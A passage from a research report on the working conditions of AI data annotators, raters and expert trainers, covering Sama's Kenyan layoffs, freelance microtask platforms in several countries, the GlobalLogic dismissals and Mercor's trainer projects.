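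More than half of the respondents said they had worked directly for a large technology company, most often OpenAI or Meta. Many probably worked for a supplier, since several people in the union's survey named both Facebook and an outsourcing firm as their employer.

### The end of the contract with Meta

On 16 April 2026 Sama gave redundancy notices to 1,108 employees in Nairobi, about a third of its Kenyan workforce. Meta had ended a contract that supported much of the work there, and Sama had failed to persuade Meta to stay, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Annepeace Alwala, who ran Sama's operations in Kenya, said changes in client programmes were standard in the industry.

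The notices came under section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act, which entitles redundant employees to at least 15 days' pay for each completed year of service. Annotators whose contracts had expired in earlier years had received no such payment.

Seven months later, the whole company was closing. Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reported on 9 November that Sama had told its creditors in a letter that it was winding down and liquidating its assets, citing lawsuits. Former moderators have sued both Sama and Meta, and Nabiswa, in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*, reports that more than 100 former workers want someone held accountable for their conditions.

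If the lawsuits were the main cause, annotators lost their jobs partly because of how Sama had treated people in a different line of work, which it had left three years earlier. Losing Meta's business probably mattered too, because suppliers can depend heavily on a single client.

The trial's findings on former employees are only partly reassuring about these workers' prospects. The 60 or so people who did well after leaving Sama left at different times, whereas the 1,108 who received notices in April had to look for work in the same city in the same month. Sama, which used to be one of the better places to apply, will not be hiring.

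## Freelance annotation on online platforms

Freelance annotators, who usually work from home, open an account on a platform, sometimes take a test, and can start without an interview. On a microtask platform such as Clickworker or Microworkers, clients post batches of short tasks at a fixed price per task, and freelancers take them until the batch runs out. On a freelance marketplace such as Upwork or Fiverr, people bid for longer jobs or advertise a service, and clients choose whom to hire. Several studies count both groups together, although marketplace freelancers can at least write to the client.

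### How a platform shares out tasks

On a microtask platform, the client sets the price and decides who may see the task, for example by limiting it to people in certain countries or with a good record. The software shows the task to everyone who qualifies, and those who claim it first get the work. *From Double to Triple Burden* (Mushro, 2025) describes María, a 34-year-old mother in Caracas who logs on to Remotasks at four in the morning. If she is fifteen minutes late, other people may have taken all the tasks.

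A platform can also ration work by nationality. *Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) reports that one platform limited Venezuelans to 10 per cent of the tasks in its international projects because it wanted a more varied workforce and thought their work unsatisfactory. Slower workers got nothing because the quota ran out before they had submitted their answers. The study, based on 2,428 questionnaires from Spanish and Latin American workers on two platforms and interviews with 58 of them, attributes the poor results to power cuts, slow internet and old computers.

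According to *Data Work in Egypt*, the software that assigns tasks favours experienced workers, so newcomers get fewer chances to build a record. Many others cannot start at all, because most annotation tools need a computer. Munir and colleagues estimate that about 60 per cent of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone.

Payments can pass through several companies. Egyptians reach Microsoft's private platform, UHRS, through vendors such as Clickworker. One worker said that Clickworker holds the money for 39 days and then sends it to PayPal, which pays it out to a card at the start of the next month. The wait can therefore last more than two months.

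### Rejected work

After a freelancer submits a task, the client or its software accepts or rejects it. The freelancer gets no pay for a rejected task, even though the client has already received the labels. Rejection also damages the freelancer's record, which other clients use to decide who may see their tasks, so a freelancer whose ten-cent task is wrongly rejected can lose far more than ten cents in earnings.

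Clients have good reason to want this power because they cannot watch anyone work and some people cheat. A Bangladeshi transcriber described uploading recordings to YouTube, downloading its automatic captions and tidying them up, which cut a job of two or three hours to less than thirty minutes. A client who wanted a human transcript to train a speech program would get another program's output instead.

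A client loses nothing by rejecting good work, so it has little reason to check its decision. Tubaro and colleagues found that complaining, even about a technical fault, took so much effort that some workers didn't try. A freelancer in Bangladesh lost $45 and his account after he completed a job that turned out to be a student's university assignment. The platform's rules forbade such work, but it had let the client advertise the job.

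The ILO surveyed 3,500 workers on five microtask platforms in 75 countries in 2015 and 2017, and almost nine in ten reported having work rejected or payment refused at some point.

### What an advertised rate is worth

Clients do not pay for the time people spend looking for tasks. If a thousand people are waiting when a client posts a hundred tasks, the client gets its labels within minutes, and the nine hundred people who get no task earn nothing for their wait. An employer would have to pay nine hundred idle annotators, but a platform can let more people sign up at almost no cost.

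Kenyan freelancers studied in Latif (2026), *Decent Work Standards and Non-Conventional Work*, worked an average of 38.8 paid hours a week and another 19.7 unpaid hours on things like searching for jobs, writing proposals and answering messages. A freelancer with these hours who took only jobs advertised at $10 an hour would earn about $6.63 per hour worked, before any platform fees.

| | Weekly income | Income per hour worked |
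|---|---|---|
| Paid hours only | $388 | $10.00 |
| Counting unpaid hours | $388 | $6.63 |
| Clients also reject one paid hour in twenty | $369 | $6.30 |
| The platform also takes 20 per cent | $295 | $5.04 |

*'Ghostcrafting AI'* (Rahman and Sultana, 2025) reports the 20 per cent commission for most major platforms. The study covered mainly marketplaces, and on a microtask platform the client may pay the fee instead of the worker. Unpaid hours also varied widely around the average. Half of the Kenyan freelancers reported ten or fewer, and someone with 39 paid hours and ten unpaid ones would make $7.96 an hour before rejections and commission. The table leaves out the average of 16.4 unpaid hours a week that these freelancers spent learning new skills.

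Casilli and Tubaro (2024), in *Temps, Genre et Micro-travail*, surveyed 804 microtask workers in nine European countries and found that they averaged only 45 to 48 minutes of paid work a day, although many logged on several times. The researchers call this fragmentation deliberate, since it keeps people available for sudden peaks in demand. Platforms and clients do benefit from the fragmentation, but a survey of workers cannot establish what platforms intend.

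### From Mechanical Turk to 2024

The best measurements of unpaid time come from Mechanical Turk. In *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2018), Hara, Adams and colleagues used software to record 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks, so the timings did not depend on anyone's memory. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4 per cent earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. The average client paid more than $11 an hour, but lower-paying clients posted far more of the work.

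Based on their own estimates, workers in the ILO's survey earned an average of $4.43 per hour of paid work in 2017, or $3.31 per hour when unpaid work is included. These averages imply about 20 minutes of unpaid work for every paid hour, compared with about 30 minutes for the Kenyan averages.

More recent figures are harder to compare. *Data Work in Egypt* found average earnings of $1.22 an hour in 2024. It compares this with the ILO's $4.43 and concludes that hourly rates have stayed frozen, though the two figures would mean a fall of nearly three quarters. The comparison doesn't reliably support either conclusion, because $4.43 was an average for 75 countries, including the United States. *Data Work in Egypt* describes the ILO figure as worldwide in one place and as covering developing countries in another.

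### Four studies of freelancers

Four recent studies asked freelancers about more than pay, though only the Latin American one was about annotators alone.

| | People and dates | Where the researchers found them | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 639 complete questionnaires in 2024, then ten small focus groups | Tasks posted on Microworkers and Clickworker | Microtasks, from annotation to clicking "like" |
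| Bangladesh | 34 interviews in Bengali and about 60 hours of observation, 2024 to 2025 | Training centres, charities, social media, referrals | 15 of the 34 did annotation |
| Latin America | 30 questionnaires in 2025 | Annotators' online groups and referrals | Annotation |
| Kenya | 52 questionnaires in 2024, and interviews with 20 of the same people | Freelancers' groups and events, Upwork, co-working spaces | Freelancing of all kinds |

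Everyone in the Kenyan study had at least a year's experience, and four in five had a degree. Latif avoided relying on platforms to find participants because stable, well-paid freelancers ignore recruitment calls there. This approach reached people whom other surveys miss, but the sample leaves out everyone who tried freelancing and soon quit. Habib, a Bangladeshi freelancer who now trains others, told Rahman and Sultana that most people drop out during the first five or six years.

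The Latin American survey is the weakest of the four. Mushro is affiliated with Sapien AI, a company that uses annotators, and recruited respondents partly through other respondents. The reported share of women, 68.8 per cent, is impossible with 30 respondents but matches 11 out of 16, so some questions probably had far fewer than 30 answers.

### Pay

The average Egyptian freelancer made $58.76 a month on platforms, about 40 per cent of the minimum wage, but worked only 12.3 hours a week. Their hourly earnings were slightly above the national average of $1.01. Many people had far too little work. Nearly half earned less than $30 in the previous month, while about 4 per cent earned more than $300. Among all respondents, the largest group had earnings that varied widely from month to month.

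The other three studies do not report hourly pay. In Latin America, half of the respondents said they were paid only sometimes or infrequently. Tubaro and colleagues report that Venezuelans solve captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, for 50 cents to $1.50 per thousand. At ten seconds each, a thousand takes almost three hours, so workers earn 18 to 54 cents an hour. If these rates are correct, Mushro's figure of $2.40 an hour for Venezuela's minimum wage cannot be right.

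Abdullah, a Bangladeshi freelancer who does data entry, annotation and design, left a clothes shop job that paid $100 a month. He still needed a part-time job at a fuel station, which paid $90 a month, to support his wife and child. The Kenyan freelancers made about 69 per cent of their income on platforms and saved a quarter of their platform earnings, but they rated the consistency of their income only 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4. Theo, another freelancer, had no work in December and more than he could handle in January.

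Freelancers in all four studies faced lower pay or worse jobs because of where they lived. An Egyptian believed that tasks paying $20 in Egypt paid $450 abroad. A Bangladeshi earned much more after he used a friend's American identity to open an account, and a Kenyan said that better jobs appear when a freelancer's profile gives an American location. None of these are controlled comparisons. Mushro reports that voice recordings from Spain can pay more than three times as much as those from Latin America, but the accent is part of what the client buys in that work, unlike in tasks such as drawing boxes around cars.

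### What the work means to freelancers

Of the Egyptian annotators, 83 per cent gave financial need as their main reason for the work. Some also judged themselves by their ratings, and one engineer considered leaving their degree off their profile to get more tasks.

In Bangladesh, freelancing had the prestige of a technology job, especially in poorer communities, but relatives did not always see it that way. Shamim, who had dropped out of a computer science course after his father died, said that some of his family did not see his work as real. He was putting off marriage until he earned more.

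Mushro argues that women in Latin America turn to annotation because they care for relatives and because economic crises leave them few other jobs. The survey supports this only in part. Respondents gave financial independence as their main reason, and low pay, lack of benefits and scarce work as the women's chief problems. More than 70 per cent had two or more jobs. Much of the evidence about care comes from María's story and other research. Her story also shows how care and annotation can conflict. She chose the work for its flexibility, but it keeps her at a screen, checking repeatedly for tasks between looking after her child and her elderly mother.

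The Kenyans were the most positive. Mercy, who has two children, called remote work life-changing and "worth the risk" of an uncertain income. Clara compared it with an office job that paid 40,000 shillings a month for ten-hour days, when her rent was 25,000. In her best year as a freelancer, she bought a plot of land without a loan. Latif warns that such satisfaction may only show that the local alternatives are worse.

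### Questioning a task

Freelancers can usually decline a task, and some in Egypt refused work that offended their morals. Questioning a task is much harder. When a group of Egyptian freelancers complained that a pay rate had fallen, the platform banned them.

Freelancers on marketplaces can talk to clients, but they know the client will rate them. Bangladeshi freelancers said clients asked for extra unpaid work, and that refusing could bring a bad review. One explained that clients think four stars out of five is praise, while on Fiverr anything below five does real harm. Freelancers also felt they had to answer every message within an hour and always send the last message. Twelve of the 34 said automated systems had penalised or banned them without a proper explanation. One had built a chatbot to detect abusive language, and the platform flagged his account because his test file contained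 such language.

Latif's respondents rated their say in platform decisions 1.07 out of 4 and clients' attention to their concerns 1.62. Highly rated freelancers could avoid clients who seemed disrespectful and negotiate better terms. This may explain why several saw little use in unions, although many belonged to groups that share skills and job leads. Mushro did not ask directly whether annotators could question a task, but notes that Spanish-speaking workers on Outlier, another Scale AI platform, repeatedly asked on its forum when tasks would return and got no answer.

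Freelancers may gain some protection from a 2026 ILO convention on platform work, which Latif mentions. The convention covers pay, automated management and account closures.

### Skills and reputation

Freelancers learn from the work. In *Learners in the loop*, Tubaro (2022) found that platform workers are highly educated and use skills, sometimes advanced ones, that companies fail to recognise. Bangladeshi freelancers named typing, English and dealing with clients as skills. Six of them had learned software from Chinese or Russian videos by copying what was on the screen. Habib began by renting a computer in an internet café for ten to twelve hours a day, and now runs a small training centre and has five people working under him.

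Freelancers have difficulty proving these skills elsewhere. Casilli and Tubaro found that workers generally cannot transfer a success score or language test result from one platform to another. Freelancers who change platforms or whose accounts are closed therefore start again from zero. One Bangladeshi worker who moved to Japan to study opened a new account because the old one no longer worked, and the platform suspended both.

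Clients often prevent freelancers from showing a portfolio, the other obvious proof of their ability. Rahman and Sultana recorded 14 cases in which clients bought work and restricted the freelancer from mentioning it. Six freelancers had been pressured to sign confidentiality agreements, and eight had been threatened with legal action for showing finished work. Some clients have trade secrets to protect, but a rule letting freelancers name the type of task without showing the data would protect most of them equally well.

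The Kenyans rated their opportunities to develop skills fairly highly, at 2.6 out of 4, but they used their own time to develop them. Restrictions on their region could also erase the ratings they had built up. Mushro gives no figures on careers but says platforms keep better-paid tasks for people who already have credentials.

In Egypt, most freelancers had friends in the technology industry, but there is little sign that platform work helped them join it. The researchers report that only 12 per cent of those with another formal job were in a highly skilled occupation, but they seem to have divided by all 666 people who answered the question. Among the 370 who had such a job, the share would be about 22 per cent, which is still low for a group in which 70 per cent had a degree.

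### French freelancers and Malagasy firms

Researchers who studied freelancers in France found that many of the French companies buying data work also used annotation firms in Madagascar, a former French colony. Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli traced this supply chain from Paris to Madagascar's capital, Antananarivo, for *The problem with annotation* (2023). They interviewed 30 people at 22 Parisian AI companies and learned that Malagasy contractors did most of the data work. They then interviewed 147 workers and managers at ten of those contractors and collected 296 questionnaires.

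Tubaro and colleagues surveyed the French freelancers in 2018 and 2019. The freelancers worked mostly for a Paris platform open only to French residents. The average income was 21 euros a month, and more than 22 per cent lived below the poverty line, according to *Yes but who are the persons who micro-work to make France's AI possible?*, a summary of the French results. Over two thirds did the tasks alongside other work. They rarely had contact with other freelancers, so they had nobody to learn from. The team found that most saw little point in learning the work or organising.

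Malagasy annotators earned between 96 and 126 euros a month, Le Ludec and Cornet write in The Conversation's *How low-paid workers in Madagascar power French tech's AI ambitions*. This was about five times what the French freelancers made, but for full-time work instead of odd hours. Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues (2024) add in *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* that around half of the pay was a performance bonus, so someone earning 110 euros could count on only about 55. The team's accounts of job security differ. Le Ludec and Cornet describe workers in registered companies as generally permanent, while Tubaro and colleagues say contracts are often short-term and report late wages.

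In Madagascar, where home internet is expensive, firms supply a computer, an internet connection and colleagues to ask for help, which platforms do not. Venezuelans working at home relied on their own ageing equipment. They got help with technical problems from relatives, friends and online groups, but still could not take tasks that needed a powerful computer or a fast connection.

Tubaro and colleagues think that the type of task largely determines which arrangement a client chooses. Platforms suit clients who want many varied examples quickly, such as voice recordings, while confidential work needs people the client can trust. For example, French shops had installed "smart" cameras to detect theft, but people on the outskirts of Antananarivo were watching the footage and spotting the thefts. The countries in the three case studies also differ in internet access, language and trade links,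 so the studies cannot show how much the type of task matters by itself. French freelancers also did some sensitive work through long chains of contractors. One checked a voice assistant for an American company through a Chinese platform, a Japanese job site, a Spanish recruiter and an Italian manager.

Having an employer did little for the Malagasy annotators' careers. Supervisors earned eight to ten times as much as annotators, and most were Malagasy. But French clients controlled the work closely and filled most middle-management posts with their own staff or other foreigners. Annotators moved sideways, for example into content moderation, more often than they were promoted. Three quarters of the workers had some higher education, and many saw the job as a first step after university. They hoped for work closer to what they had studied, but such jobs were scarce in the city.

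## Raters and expert trainers in the United States

American data workers in a 2025 survey earned a median of $15 an hour, slightly more than entry-level staff at Sama had made in a nine-hour shift five years earlier. Professionals who write model answers for chatbots can earn several times that rate. American annotators report little of the influence or career prospects that come with higher pay in many trades. However, most of the evidence comes from a union and from journalists, who tend to hear more from people with complaints.

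### A survey by a union

The Communications Workers of America (CWA) ran the survey between April and July 2025 with TechEquity, an advocacy group. The Alphabet Workers Union, a CWA affiliate, organises staff and contractors of Google's parent company. The survey's organisers tested the questions on union members, then shared the questionnaire on social media and through workers' networks. They received 160 responses and interviewed 15 of the respondents for about an hour each.

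Respondents worked for 28 suppliers, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Many were raters, who score the output of a search engine or AI model. Kirn Gill, a rater at Telus, said that Google runs one search through two versions of its software and shows him the results side by side. He ranks them by how well they serve the user and the quality of the pages. Other raters mark a chatbot's answers for accuracy, tone and relevance.

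Like those from the African moderators' union, these survey answers are better evidence of what conditions exist than of how common they are. The American union also wants to make a public case, and some of its figures are inconsistent. It reports that 86 per cent of respondents worry about paying their bills, but the shares who worry often and sometimes add up to 89 per cent.

### Paid and unpaid hours

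Respondents were paid for a median of 29 hours a week. The union multiplied this by the median wage and by 52 weeks to estimate annual earnings of $22,620. The estimate is rough because it assumes that people had work all year, and those earning the median wage may not have worked the median hours. More than half of the respondents had at least one other job, a quarter relied on public assistance, and 23 per cent had health insurance from their employer.

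Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent were paid for this time. Someone who works 29 hours at $15 an hour and waits another eight hours unpaid earns $11.76 for each hour at the desk. Over half took unpaid tests to qualify for projects, and sometimes the work never came.

Most respondents had to meet an average estimated time for each task, similar to the average handling time in the Indian centres. One Telus worker described getting five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. If the check took ten minutes, Telus paid for five. At $14 an hour, the top of the range Gill gave for Telus, a worker who took twice the allotted time on every task would earn $7 for an hour's work, less than the federal minimum wage of $7.25.

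Almost a third of the respondents said that a supplier had suspended them, usually without pay. One suspended worker on Outlier, Scale AI's platform, got what looked like a template email in reply to a complaint, and the platform's formal channels did not help. Three months later, a manager whom the worker happened to know reversed the suspension.

The Communications Workers of America concludes that American data workers face conditions like those in poorer countries. The comparison is fair for unpaid waiting, time limits and secrecy, but not for hourly pay. American workers earn more per hour, though rents in Virginia or Texas are also far higher than in Nairobi.

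### Untrained for the task, and stuck in the job

According to the union, 87 per cent of respondents regularly got tasks for which they had too little training, but that figure includes everyone except the 13 per cent who answered "never". Twenty per cent said it happened several times a day, 26 per cent several times a week and 37 per cent at least once a month. Nearly half therefore had the problem in an ordinary week, which is serious in itself.

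A GlobalLogic rater in Texas had to reach 97 per cent accuracy using documents that did not cover the range of answers the chatbot gave. Google had encouraged raters to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 it began asking them to rate the parts they understood. A rater with no medical training might then approve the clear prose of an answer that recommends the wrong drug.

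Raters could see such problems but had few ways to correct them. Some said the rating forms left no room for the detailed comments that could have improved the tool. An Outlier worker with a business background had an answer marked down by a reviewer who knew less about the subject. Managers discouraged an appeal because of the work involved, and advised the worker to raise their average by doing more tasks.

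The union's section on careers is titled "Dead end jobs". Some respondents had been promoted, but a worker with a PhD said that promotion brought more work for little more money, and that people whose managers had promised them raises were among the first to lose their jobs. Another worker with a PhD had responded to a search for biologists, but only one task had ever separated the biologists from other workers. A worker for Digitive, one of GlobalLogic's subcontractors, found that confidentiality agreements made it hard to describe the job on a CV. Digitive's workers had lost free access to online courses, while full-time employees kept it.

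The median respondent had been with the same employer for a year, and 21 per cent for more than three. These people were still in their jobs, so their eventual stays will be longer and the median can't be compared with the 12 to 18 months that managers of annotation firms gave Wang and colleagues.

Many respondents nevertheless wanted to stay if pay and conditions improved. They could work from home at hours they chose, which mattered especially to carers and to the 34 per cent who reported a disability. One respondent had left a campus job after catching Covid-19 three times.

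### The dismissals at GlobalLogic

GlobalLogic, owned by the Japanese group Hitachi, supplies raters for Google's chatbot Gemini and for AI Overviews, the summaries in Google's search results. Those it calls super raters must have a master's degree or a PhD, and typically include writers and teachers. Google's suppliers don't always make the job clear beforehand. In 2024, a recruiter contacted Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer in Texas, on LinkedIn about a vaguely titled writing job, according to a Guardian article that Casilli (2025) reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*.

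According to HR Grapevine (2025), super raters employed directly by GlobalLogic earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through subcontractors earned $18 to $22. Over a full-time year of 2,000 hours, the difference is about $20,000.

In early 2025 a super rater and task lead named Levario sent colleagues a union questionnaire about pay and conditions. He told Bloomberg, in a report carried by Fortune (2025), that GlobalLogic introduced a new policy on "social spaces" that same month. The union complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the right to organise, accusing GlobalLogic of barring raters from discussing pay and of firing one of them. In April GlobalLogic workers published a letter demanding equal pay and job security, as The Nation (2025) reported. In July the company ordered its raters in Austin back to the office, but several could not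 return because of disability, caring duties or the cost of travel.

In August it dismissed more than 200 contractors in at least two rounds, according to AI News' *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* (2025), which reproduces much of WIRED's investigation. Andrew Lauzon, who had rated answers and written prompts since March 2024, learned of his dismissal by email. When he asked why, he was told that the project was ramping down. A later report by the news agency AFP, which Casilli posted as *New Report by AFP*, gives almost 250 dismissals and dates them to September.

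There are three possible explanations for the dismissals. GlobalLogic told Lauzon that the project was shrinking, but the company was still hiring, though perhaps for other skills. The workers suspect retaliation. That could explain the dismissal of the two who complained to the labour board that the company had fired them for speaking up, but it less obviously explains the dismissal of 200 people. The third explanation is automation, as WIRED saw internal documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was using raters' work to train a system that would rate answers automatically. All three could be true, since a company that expects to need fewer raters has less reason to keep those who organise.

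The National Labor Relations Board's record, *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025), lists allegations of retaliation and coercive rules. The case was still open in December 2025, ten months after the union filed it, and the board had not ruled on the allegations. The record names GlobalLogic and Hitachi as employers but not Google. PhoneArena quotes Google as saying that the raters work for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors and "not Alphabet".

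The board rejected a similar argument in another case, which concerned writers at the supplier Accenture who work on Google's help pages. In 2024 the writers had won a contract guaranteeing remote work, 30 days' notice of layoffs, six weeks' severance pay and no monitoring of their keystrokes. When they sought a second contract, they wanted Google to join the negotiations. On 8 April 2026, in NLRB's *Accenture d/b/a Accenture Flex and Google, LLC* (2026), the board treated Google as a joint employer, a company that shares an employer's duties towards another firm's staff, and ordered it to bargain. Google said it would appeal because it did not consider itself the writers' employer, though it had no objection to their union, as Smith (2026) reported in *Google Will Appeal NLRB’s Joint Employer Ruling*.

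The ruling does not cover raters. If it survives the appeal, raters could try the same argument, but they would first have to win union recognition at GlobalLogic and then show that Google controls their conditions. Raters' one clear success so far came in 2023, when pressure from workers won Google's search raters their first pay rise, from as little as $10 an hour to $14, with a promise of $15 by the end of the year. Gill was still earning $14 in 2025, though the promise may not have covered his employer.

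### How a project for expert trainers runs

*You Could Be Next* (2026), Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, uses the pseudonym Katya for the writer whose first project at Mercor stopped after two days. Dzieza spoke to more than 30 workers, most of whom feared retaliation if he named them.

Katya answered an advertisement offering copywriting work from $45 an hour. It led to Mercor's website, where she had to turn on her camera for an interview with a voice AI called Melvin, which asked detailed questions about her CV. A few weeks later Mercor offered her a job if she signed a contract, passed a background check and installed monitoring software on her computer. It then added her to the project's Slack channel.

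The industry calls marking criteria like Katya's "rubrics". Other people check the rubrics or use them to grade a chatbot's answers. Some write out the steps they took to reach the ideal answer, in the style of a chatbot's reasoning, so that the model can learn to follow the same steps.

Clients often want rubrics only for questions that their model gets wrong, so trainers must first find such a question, called a "stumper". On some Mercor projects, a team of professionals spends days inventing the paperwork of an imaginary business, such as a mining company considering a move into data centres. A second team uses these emails, forecasts and slides to set tasks that the model fails, then writes the answers and grading criteria. One worker described spending several 16-hour days producing such documents.

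Trainers decide what a good answer contains but have hardly any say over the rest of the work. The client chooses the subject, the supplier sets the pay and the time, and a trainer who discovers the client's name is not allowed to tell anyone, even colleagues. Chris, a television writer, complained that managers in their twenties answered requests for guidance with a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, captioned "Use your judgment". Trainers who judged wrongly could lose the job.

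Monitoring software called Insightful recorded Chris's working time to the second. Mercor could deduct time that the program classed as unproductive, and after a few idle minutes he was asked whether he had been working. Suppliers say they need such software to count hours and to stop trainers from using AI, because AI use would spoil the human expertise they sell. Deadlines can lead trainers to use AI anyway. A retail specialist had to find tasks that a model could not do, and Mercor cut her target from eight hours a task to five, then to three and a half. She switched Insightful off, asked Copilot and ChatGPT for help, and had another chatbot make sure the result did not sound like AI.

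### Why projects stop and pay falls

The stops and starts come partly from how AI companies develop models. A company finds that its model is weak in chemistry, so it pays a supplier to find chemists. They work until there is enough data for a trial, then wait while the company trains the model and examines the result. The company may then want only organic chemistry, or biology, or a different supplier. Often the supplier doesn't know what the company will want next either, a senior employee at one supplier told Dzieza.

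A change in the instructions can also lower pay. Suppose a supplier has quoted the client a price based on three hours of work per task at $50 an hour, or $150 in wages. If the new instructions make the task take four hours, the wages rise to $200. Unless the client pays more, the supplier has to cover the extra $50 itself, cut the hourly rate to $37.50, or keep the rate and require workers to finish in three hours.

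Nearly all the Mercor workers Dzieza interviewed said that demands grew while time and pay shrank. Katya's third project closely resembled her first, but it also required her to defeat the model, allowed no extra time, and paid $8 an hour less. Chris said that when he went over the target time, he stopped the clock and kept working unpaid. When workers do this, they effectively earn a fixed amount per task instead of an hourly wage. The table applies the retail specialist's three target times to an assumed rate of $45 an hour, because Dzieza does not give her actual rate.

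| Target per task | Pay per task | Hourly earnings if the task still takes eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $360.00 | $45.00 |
| 5 hours | $225.00 | $28.13 |
| 3.5 hours | $157.50 | $19.69 |

Mercor sometimes cut the rate openly. Lindsay, an illustrator in her fifties, joined about 5,000 people tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. In November 2025 Mercor ended the project early and invited them to another, which turned out to be the same job for $16 an hour. Mercor had closed the help channel and workers could no longer message each other privately, so thousands posted their questions in the two remaining channels.

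The new rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor would not actively hire there but that people already on the project could continue. Mercor treats its trainers as independent contractors, who have no right to a minimum wage, overtime or sick pay. The plaintiffs in three class actions filed in the six months before Dzieza's article argue that Mercor controls trainers so closely that they are really employees. Scale AI was settling a similar suit.

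American labour law protects trainers only if a court accepts that they are employees. Even then, that protection might not last, because a supplier can recruit in another state or country. Glenn Danas, a lawyer whose firm is suing Mercor, pointed out that Uber needs drivers in the city where it operates, whereas data companies can move the work.

### Advertised and earned pay

The title of a 2026 Advisor Perspectives column, *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?*, gives the top rate in the market. However, advertised rates, including those that the job board AITraining.jobs collects, do not guarantee hours. Most of the rates that workers report are far lower, though the groups in the table do different work.

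| Work | Hourly rate | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the market, February 2026 | $1,000 | Reported in a headline |
| Copywriting at Mercor, Katya's first job | From $45 | Advertised |
| Super raters employed by GlobalLogic | $28 to $32 | Reported |
| Super raters employed by subcontractors | $18 to $22 | Reported |
| Tagging videos at Mercor | $21, then $16 | Paid |
| Independent contractors in the union's survey | $20.50 (median) | Reported by about 20 people |
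| All workers in the union's survey | $15 (median) | Reported by 137 people |

Mercor pays its contractors more than $2 million a day, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’*, and says that about 30,000 people work on its platform each week. If both figures describe the same period, contractors actually earn roughly $470 a week on average, equivalent to about ten hours at $45 an hour. Over a full year, that is about $24,000, close to the union's figure for data workers in general. The average includes both doctors who work a few hours in the evening and people who have no other income, and it does not show how many weeks a typical trainer works.

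Some people do well. Dzieza met a playwright who made $10,000 a month and a chemist who also found paid work singing and playing poker for AI. Katya had enjoyed her first project and said it felt "like having a real job". In response to the complaints in the article, Mercor said that the work is inherently contract work that can pause or end at any time, and that many workers had expected a full-time job. That answer is reasonable for someone with a salary elsewhere, but it doesn't help Chris, whose only income came from Mercor, or Mimi, a screenwriter and single mother who waited five weeks for a project that managers kept saying was imminent.

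### Training a replacement

In the union's survey, 52 per cent of respondents believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36 per cent believed they were training it to replace their own. Their employers often tell them little about what the data are for, and the evidence for these beliefs is stronger for some jobs than for others.

The evidence that AI is being trained to take over workers' tasks is fairly strong for rating. Besides the documents WIRED saw, a Digitive worker on Google projects reported rating AI answers to tasks about rating AI. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture, did not expect software to match her team, whose style guide had 400 rules. But her employer was cutting the guide to about 200, and she feared managers would accept worse writing so they could stop paying writers.

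The evidence is more indirect for the professions that trainers come from. Chris lost a regular television job before he joined Mercor, so his own data could not have caused the loss. He later learned that his former employer was drafting episodes with ChatGPT. Another Mercor worker was training a model to choose job candidates as a recruiter would. The worker thought the model would help to eliminate recruiters, and the client seemed to have that sort of use in mind. But employers may keep a job even when a model can imitate part of it. One senior rater in the survey cited projections that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed, and did not think it could replace the rater's own skills.

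The clearest case of AI models replacing trainers is on the training projects themselves. One linguist wrote rubrics for a year, submitting three or four a week. By late 2025 the models found the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about, and he was lucky to finish one rubric a week. His colleagues had the same trouble, and the project ended. Five months later he was still out of work, because the new projects wanted doctors, teachers and human-resources managers.

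Some people take the work knowing that it may help AI replace them. Mimi quoted a documentary-maker who felt he had been handed a shovel to dig his own grave. Katie Williams, a video editor who had captioned and rated clips for Mercor for six months, told the Wall Street Journal that she joked with friends about training AI to take her job, Futurism reported. Mimi was more worried that professional work would become like taxi driving and food delivery, with no guaranteed hours or breaks.

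### What comes after

There is very little evidence that this work leads to permanent jobs. More than a third of the union's respondents were full-time employees, so some suppliers offer steady posts, but a full-time post did not in itself protect workers from layoffs. None of the trainers Dzieza describes had moved from a project into a permanent job at a supplier or an AI company. Nobody seems to have tracked American trainers over several years, as Atkin and colleagues did with applicants in Nairobi, so some successes may have gone unrecorded. Advisor Perspectives is doubtful about AI careers more generally and describes new occupations such as prompt engineer as rare.

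Confidentiality makes it harder for trainers to use their experience to advance their careers. One Mercor agreement lets them say little more than that they provided expertise in some field to improve a leading AI lab's models. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the data industry for about a decade, told Dzieza that AI companies benefit from this because raters who can't prove what they have done can't charge for their experience. Freelancers in Bangladesh had the same problem when clients would not let them show finished work.

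Trainers therefore mostly apply for another project. Suppliers have little reason to limit applications, since an AI conducts the interviews and idle contractors cost them nothing. Katya had applied for dozens of projects and been accepted for three. One Texan trainer with a master's degree in divinity, who had taught voice models to respond with appropriate emotion, found his task list empty one morning and the support button not working. He decided to become a chaplain. Katya turned down the $16 project and applied to a coffee shop, where she expected predictable hours, but one of her paused projects started again.

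## Data annotation as a recognised occupation in China

Freelancers in Bangladesh and trainers at Mercor have trouble proving their skills, but in China they could take an exam to do so. On 25 February 2020, the labour ministry, the market regulator and the statistics bureau added 16 occupations to the national list (Cheng, *16 new professions recognized by HR, Social Security ministry*, 2020). These included artificial intelligence trainer, supply chain manager and respiratory therapist (China Daily, *16个新职业诞生 主要集中在新兴产业和现代服务业领域*, 2020). In 2026, the Shanghai Municipal Government still described artificial intelligence trainer as one of the new jobs created by AI (*AI opens new employment windows*).

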